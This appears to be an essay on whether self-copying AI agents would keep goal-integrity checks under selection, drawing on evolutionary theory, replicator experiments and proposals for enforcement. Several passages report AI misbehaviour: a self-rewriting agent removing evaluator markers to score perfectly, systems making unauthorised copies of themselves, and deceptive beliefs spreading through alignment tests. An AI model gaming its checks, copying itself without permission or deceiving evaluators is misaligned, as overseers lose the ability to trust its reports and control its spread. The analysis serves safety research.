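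People and AI systems can remove a check much more easily. A programmar might leave it out of a new version, or, if running the check is a learned habit, training that rewards speed might remove it. One such change can affect many agents at once. If an operator with 1% of the market drops the slower hourly digest, the variant without it needs only 13,000 generations to reach half the population, a third of the earlier figure. Companies may also have built their agents differently from the start, and exact copying then preserves those differences for selection to act on.

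The argument from exact copying also overlooks part of Price's equation. The version that Yudkowsky used contains only the effect of selection. The full equation, which Harris derives in reviewing the theory of biological evolution, has a second term:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic) + average change from parent to offspring

The average in the second term gives more weight to parents with more offspring. If all agents are identical, the covariance is zero, but the second term can still be large. Suppose every agent runs the check, and then 2% of newly designed successors leave it out. The share of agents that check falls to 98% in one generation without any selection. Selection can now act on the difference, but with s at 0.00035 it lowers the share by only another 0.0007 percentage points in the next generation. If 2% of successors drop the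 check in every generation and none restore it, about half the agents will skip it after 34 generations, far sooner than under selection alone.

Harris built his own model of AIs that design their successors. Random mutations make small, roughly reversible changes to an organism's genes, but an AI can design a successor that has little in common with it. He represents the possible designs as an endless tree, and each AI's descendants move along it without returning to an earlier design. In this model, average fitness doesn't have to rise and can even fall towards zero.

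The result changes if AIs can make exact copies. Harris assumes that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself, and that fitness has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, he proves that average fitness converges on the highest level that any reachable design can attain or approach. Locked copies preserve successful designs while other lineages keep producing new ones. Exact copying thus makes selection between designs more effective, and if the fittest design skips the check, the population will end up skipping it. The proof gives no timescale, and the model leaves out communication between AIs.

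### What accuracy costs living cells

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection hadn't reduced mutation rates to zero, since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three forces that biologists now consider. Harmful mutations favour greater accuracy in copying DNA, while the occasional helpful mutation favours less. The energy and time that a cell spends on proofreading and repair also favour less accuracy.

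Cells do check their copies. The enzyme that copies DNA picks each letter from four candidates, and the right one binds most tightly. According to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*, this difference alone would lead to one error in every 10,000 to 100,000 letters, but the real rate in organisms such as animals and plants is around one in a billion. Hopfield's *Kinetic proofreading* (1974) described how cells can make fewer errors by spending energy on an extra step after the first binding. This step gives the letter another chance to fall off, and a wrong letter usually does because it binds loosely. If each of two stages lets through one wrong letter in 10,000, together they let through one in 100 million.

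Many enzymes that copy DNA can also cut out a letter they have just added. According to *Fidelity of DNA replication*, this makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate. *Excessive excision of correct nucleotides during DNA synthesis explained by replication hurdles* reports that the enzymes also remove some correct letters, so the checking continually wastes some work.

It is less clear how much these checks slow an organism's growth. In the model of DNA copying in *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading*, greater accuracy always means slower copying. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only near a system's limits, although real proofreading systems seem to operate close to those limits. Lafond and colleagues found well-supported evidence of a drawback to greater accuracy only in viruses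 that store their genes as RNA. In HIV, for instance, more accurate versions of the copying enzyme work more slowly.

Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains why copying errors persist even if greater accuracy doesn't reduce fitness. As copying improves, fewer errors remain, so each further improvement helps less. Eventually the advantage falls below about 1/N, where N is the effective population size, and becomes too small for selection to overcome genetic drift. Species with large effective populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found this pattern, and also found lower mutation rates in species with more protein-coding DNA, where a mutation is more likely to do harm.

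Lafond and colleagues give these mutation rates, which the last row compares with the example agent:

| Organism or agent | Errors per letter or bit |
|---|---|
| Human | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per generation |
| Thale cress, a small plant | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per generation |
| *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per generation |
| *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled animal-like organism | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² per generation |
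| Example agent with error correction | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per day |

The agent's accuracy comes from engineering, so no drift barrier prevented it from reaching its current level. But a drift barrier could prevent competition from maintaining any further check against accidents. Such a check can prevent at most 0.00002 errors per agent per day. If a generation is one day and there are fewer than about 50,000 independent competitors, selection for the check would be too weak to overcome drift, even if the check used no resources.

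Biologists still disagree about how much the drift barrier explains. Lafond and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time influenced both mutation rate and effective population size, but population size had no separate effect on mutation rate. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* also casts doubt on whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. These doubts concern what sets mutation rates in nature and don't affect the arithmetic of weak selection in small populations.

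Organisms sometimes evolve to copy their DNA less accurately because the errors help them. In a long-running experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, three evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher within 8,500 generations. Lafond and colleagues report that these three then adapted faster than the populations that had kept the original rate. A mutation that raises the mutation rate can spread because it is inherited along with any helpful mutation it produces. Accuracy can later partly recover. After one population's mutation rate had risen 150-fold, two further mutations each halved it within about 10,000 generations.

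An agent that skips a check could benefit in the same way. Because it copies itself whole, its descendants inherit both the omission and any growth-promoting change in goals that the check would have caught. If such a change raises growth by 5%, the lineage can go from one in a million to half the population in about 280 generations. The same spread would take 39,000 generations if the lineage's only advantage were the time saved on hourly digests. Such a change is far more likely to come from training or redesign than from a flipped bit, and comparing digests can't distinguish it from ordinary learning. Agents that skip behavioural tests may therefore gain the greatest advantage, in addition to already saving the most by skipping them.

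## Agents that copy themselves, and the price of staying unchanged

Hintze ran an experiment that can be compared with the formulas for selection, using small language models that reproduce and compete for computing power. The models had no goals to protect, but each had a text to copy, and copying it accurately took computing power that could otherwise have gone into producing more offspring.

### Language models that reproduce

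Each model passes on a string of text, its genome, in a repeating cycle:

1. A program that plays the part of the environment prompts the model, which writes out the genome.
2. The environment runs the genome as a computer program, which builds a new model.
3. The new model trains on the genome until it can write the text out in turn.

The environment samples each character from the probabilities the model gives it. A poorly trained model therefore makes mistakes, which are the mutations. In this experiment, copy fidelity is the share of a model's offspring whose genomes are exact copies.

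Of every 20 copies the first model made, 14 or 15 were exact. The rest all failed to reproduce, because most of the genome was program code and nearly any change broke it. One offspring saved its trained network under a garbled file name, so the environment didn't find it.

Hintze then built a much worse copier to see whether selection would improve it. He added 48 lines to the genome that set properties such as network size and learning rate, so that a mutation could change the model slightly without breaking it. He gave each of 100 models a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. A model used part of this on its own training, and each offspring took another trillion. He drew the next generation of 100 at random from all the offspring.

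Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. All the working models at the end carried the same two mutations:

| Model | Operations for training | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 trillion | 24 | 2 |
| With a wider network | 18.5 trillion | 21 | 12 |
| With a wider network and a higher learning rate | 14.5 trillion | 25 | 21 |

The wider network needed 19% more resources to train and left room for three fewer offspring, but it still spread because it produced six times as many exact copies. Selection can therefore favour accurate copying even when accuracy takes more resources. It did so here because most errors stopped a model from reproducing, whereas an error that changes only an agent's goals does not.

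In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, without counting how many of their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Selection can remove a safeguard completely if skipping it gives an immediate advantage and the damage appears a generation later.

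### What happened to the rest of the genome

In three further experiments, Hintze followed single lines of descent and added extra content to each genome. One genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which had no effect on reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. Another genome carried a short story. Two deletions helped cut the story from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources to make. The third carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The game score decided which offspring continued the line, and the table was perfect after 107 steps.

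A goal that has no effect on an agent's growth is like the facts, and one that takes up a lot of resources is like the story. But how fast a goal changes depends on how the models copy. Each line of facts had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of mutating per step, whereas the example agent, with error correction, has about 0.00002 wrong bits a day across all its weights. The models also had no goal-integrity check. Comparing a digest of the facts with a digest of the originals would have detected the first changed letter.

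Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. Each model wrote a short program that copied its weights and changed a few at random, and the model's success in the block game determined how many offspring it had. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor got half of its trials right, and the working models averaged only between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them.

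Twelve populations at that rate survived by switching mutation off. In nearly all their working models, a "#" had appeared in the line of code that changed the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of the line. From then on, every child was bit-identical to its parent. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which identical children could not reproduce, all 80 died out.

These populations evolved exact copying without any model preferring it. Mutations were blind and often fatal, so a model that stopped mutating had more surviving offspring. Training also changes an agent, but it usually makes the agent better at something. The models were also tiny. Those that inherited weights had about 11,000 of them, roughly a hundred million times fewer than the example agent.

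A larger test used text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, to train a new network. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre GPU, the new model could write out the genome almost perfectly. But on standard tests of ability, its margin over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. A digest of the genome could have matched even though the new model lacked most of what its parent had learned.

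Copying the weights exactly and then training the copy further would be the method most like the example agent's own growth. Hintze discusses this method but did not test it.

### The growth an unchanged agent gives up

An agent that accepts only exact copies of itself also rejects every improvement. Suppose two lines of agents start with the same number of members. One stays bit-identical and spends 0.035% of its time computing an hourly digest. The other learns, and so grows 5% faster per generation.

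| Rival | Growth advantage over the unchanged, checking agents | Rivals per unchanged agent after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, skips the digest | 0.035% | 1.04 |
| Learns, computes the digest | 5% | 148 |
| Learns, skips the digest | 5.035% | 154 |

The lost learning matters 143 times as much as the hashing. Starting from one agent in a million, learners with a constant 5% advantage would make up half the population after about 280 generations. If each generation's learning added another 5%, they would need 23 generations.

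A digest is also practical for the learning agents, as the table shows. They sign a new one after each round of training, which reveals any tampering before the next round. But they also need behavioural tests of what they have learned.

If a generation is one day and the agents train every night, a test that rules out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 0.7% of their time, so they keep most of the gain from learning. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 7%, which is more than they gain from learning. Training and testing once a week instead would cut the stricter test to 1% of their time, but they would probably learn less.

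Testing also delays improvements, even if it runs on spare hardware. If learning adds g to an agent's growth rate in each generation and testing takes d generations, the agent's growth rate is always about g × d below that of a rival that doesn't wait. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes the example agent 7.2 days. With improvements of only 0.1% a day, the delay would reduce its growth by 0.7%, about twenty times as much as the hourly digest does.

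An unchanged agent can also lose ground because the world changes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and only the agents that chose it reproduce. A line of agents grows fastest in the long run if the share choosing each action matches that action's chance of success. Suppose the first action's chance rises from 40% to 60%, but a line of agents goes on choosing it 40% of the time. The growth it loses per generation is

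0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

or about 8%, some 230 times the loss from the hourly digest.

Lo and Zhao simulated how long a population would take to eliminate 99% of this loss if one agent in 10,000 already behaved in the new way:

| How the agents change | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Behaviour is fixed, and only selection acts | 145 |
| Agents close a tenth of the remaining gap per generation and pass this on | 22 |
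| Agents also try out a variant of themselves before learning | 6.2 |

When agents' behaviour is fixed, the population adapts because the agents with the old behaviour almost disappear. Learning looks rather good in this model because the model has it always move agents in the right direction and use no resources.

Lo and Zhao also consider agents that learn towards a wrong target because their evaluator made a mistake. Searching through more variants then only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. In this model, the right behaviour is the one that is best for growth, so agents that have it grow faster and selection eventually corrects the population. If the agents' makers intended some other behaviour, selection wouldn't restore it.

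In Harris's model, agents that "lock" their design and copy themselves exactly take over the whole population if fitness has an upper limit. Without that limit, a new design can always outgrow all the accumulated copies of older ones. AI systems are still improving quickly, so an agent that locks its design now would have to survive a long period of falling behind newer designs.

### Ellen and Landry's objection

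Ellen and Landry think that even an AI determined to preserve its goals would fail. They mean a fully autonomous AI that keeps learning and maintains and replaces its own hardware. Ellen accepts that a computer can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a reference copy, but their objection concerns errors that have no reference copy.

Each level of a digital system needs its own definition of an error, and the definitions become vaguer the further the level is from the bits. A checksum, for example, can show that a message crossed a network undamaged, but the message may contain a malicious program. Antivirus software may catch the program, but not a set of harmless-looking training examples that teach a neural network to misbehave in some rare situation.

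Ellen and Landry add that an AI's code affects the world, which in turn affects which code survives. Hardware wears out, and the AI has to replace it. Any variant of a part or program that causes more copies of itself will become more common, whether or not it serves the AI's goals. To prevent this, a controller would have to predict the effects of everything the AI runs. They argue that the controller would need more code than the parts it monitors, that its corrections would come too late, and that it would need a controller of its own.

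Critics have answered that an AI could store its controller with so much redundancy that it never changes, and let the controller direct other parts that do change. They have also argued that a single AI without rivals can't evolve because it isn't a population. Ellen replies that its parts are a population. Critics also say that selection among those parts might be too weak to have any measurable effect before the sun dies. Ellen expects this selection to work much faster than biological evolution but has not calculated a rate.

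The point about levels is well supported. Subliminal learning, for instance, leaves no wrong bits for an error-correcting code to repair. It is less clear that control must therefore fail. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without tracking individual air molecules, and a controller may need to detect only the effects that matter to its goal.

Selection among parts also requires that parts pass on their differences. If a factory builds every replacement from the same blueprint, a cooling fan that lasts longer leaves no more copies than any other. If the AI reorders whichever model of fan lasted longest, fans will evolve, but by a standard the AI has chosen. The danger is that a standard could depart from the goal without anyone noticing. How serious this is depends on the missing rate. With a selection coefficient of one in a billion, a variant would take about 14 billion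 generations to spread from one in a million to half of the population.

### Domesticated or feral

Ellen and Landry's AI, unlike present systems, has escaped human control of its reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue that this makes a great difference. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, but each can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Most computer viruses, for instance, are a marginal case because their copies don't vary. AI development is also unusual because companies borrow improvements from one another, redesign systems in large leaps and choose between designs with some idea of what each will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility.

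Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, are more worried. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treats these as equivalent to domestication and going feral. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous. They disagree mainly about how close it is, and Boudry considers the warning overstated.

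Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that deceives people may also gain influence over them and use it to reproduce. They cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They argue for regulation now because the worst outcome might be the collapse of society. Their argument concerns how to act under uncertainty and doesn't settle how likely such a collapse is.

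The reports of self-copying show that AI systems can replicate, but an AI that copies its weight file exactly passes on no variation. Hintze found that five of nine leading AI models could write a working, evolving replicator when he described the set-up to them. But those replicators were tiny programs, and when he tried to copy a real language model by teaching, the copy lost most of the original's abilities. Copies that spread without permission and then kept learning would both replicate and vary.

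Whether agents stay vigilant depends mainly on who controls their reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication in terms of this control, and gives the example of breeders who don't let dogs that attack people reproduce. Breeders can preserve a trait even if it slows an animal's growth, and AI developers could preserve goal-integrity checks in the same way. But developers also compete, and a company that breeds vigilant agents pays for their vigilance and may lose customers to a company that doesn't.

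Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing reviews of AI systems, to determine when a deployment can evolve enough to need controls on its replication.

### A fixed core with parts that change

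An agent might avoid most of the drawbacks of staying unchanged by freezing only the part that holds its goals, as some of Ellen and Landry's critics suggest. The chess program already works this way.

Hintze's block-catching experiment offers some support for the idea. The genome contained instructions to vary only the 64 letters that controlled the player. On average, 16 of every 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside those letters, and the line learned the game as quickly as an ordinary search program. In the populations that inherited weights, mutations could occur anywhere, and most mutations that had an effect damaged the copying code. Separating the player from the copying code let the line copy itself accurately and still improve.

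The part that was supposed to stay fixed also changed. At step 2, a mutation doubled the computing power needed to make a copy. At step 97, the code that produced variation damaged itself and could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used. Selection did not act against either change because it depended only on the game score. A digest of everything outside the 64 letters would have revealed both changes.

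For the language model, the core could be the original trillion weights, frozen and hashed every hour. The core would set the aims and approve plans, while a searchable memory and some specialised models kept learning. Hashing the core would be easy, but the agent would lose growth in two other ways:

- The core has to review what the other parts propose. If it reviews every action, as a supervising copy would, the overhead is about 10%, twice what the rival gains by learning. Reviewing one action in ten reduces the overhead to about 1%.
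- The core can make use of an improvement only if it understands it well enough to approve it. If it captures four-fifths of the gain from learning, the agent grows 4% faster than an unchanged one while its rival grows 5% faster.

Including the digest, the disadvantage is about 2% per generation. A rival that starts as one agent in a million needs about 680 generations to make up half the population, compared with 280 against a completely frozen agent. Freezing only the core therefore delays the rival's spread, but the length of the delay depends on how far the learning parts move beyond what the core can follow. The core's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same, because the other parts supply much of the text it reads.

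### Checks imposed by whoever allocates computing power

The disadvantage disappears if agents can't gain by skipping a check. Every agent needs hardware, so the owners of data centres, or a government that regulates them, could refuse to run agents that skip it. Harris's model assumes this kind of control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

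Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every agent. Suppose they examine a random share q of the agents in each generation and shut down any that skip the check. A variant that skips it gains s from the saving but loses a share q of its members, so its net advantage is about s − q. It will decline if q is greater than s.

| What a variant gains by breaking the rule | s | Agents to inspect per generation |
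|---|---|---|
| Time saved on an hourly digest | 0.035% | more than 1 in 2,900 |
| Time saved on a strict weekly test | 1% | more than 1 in 100 |
| Learning, where the rule allows only exact copies | 5% | more than 1 in 20 |

If an inspection catches only half the offenders, inspectors need to examine twice as many agents. Even so, enforcing a digest check would take very little work, and remote attestation would let a computer do most of it.

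Behavioural tests are harder to enforce because agents can pass them without having the intended values. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled this with simulated AI systems, each made up of a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value to the world and a separate effect on the system's score in an alignment test, and systems with higher scores have more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value. When beliefs' effects on the score were unrelated to their true value, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% or so of the total at the start to 35% at the end. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

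Eicher then tried several remedies in a more complex version. A steadily improving evaluator reduced the share of deceptive beliefs, but average test scores fell. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the true value when used alone. Combining both remedies with random changes to the beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points without lowering the scores. The beliefs in this model act independently and have fixed values, so the percentages are weak evidence about real AI systems, but the simulation does illustrate how a compulsory test spreads whatever passes it.

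Agents can also interfere with the test. Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant was supposed to stop making up results from tools it hadn't used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluators used to detect made-up results. Inspectors therefore need to keep the test and its records where the agents can't change them.

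Enforcement covers only the hardware that inspectors can reach, and an agent running on hacked machines doesn't need anyone to allocate it computing power. Hintze thinks a large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect today because it needs so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The example agent occupies 16 accelerators, so a thousand stolen copies would need 16,000.

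Legal data centres with different rules could be a more lasting problem. Suppose 90% of computing power is in places that enforce a check and 10% is in places that don't, and that owners reinvest their earnings in more hardware. If the check is an hourly digest, the places without it would need about 6,300 generations to reach half of all computing power. They would need only 44 if the rule is that agents must stay unchanged while others gain 5% by learning. An hourly digest requirement could therefore last a long time even if some countries didn't adopt it, but a ban on learning would need nearly every country to take part.
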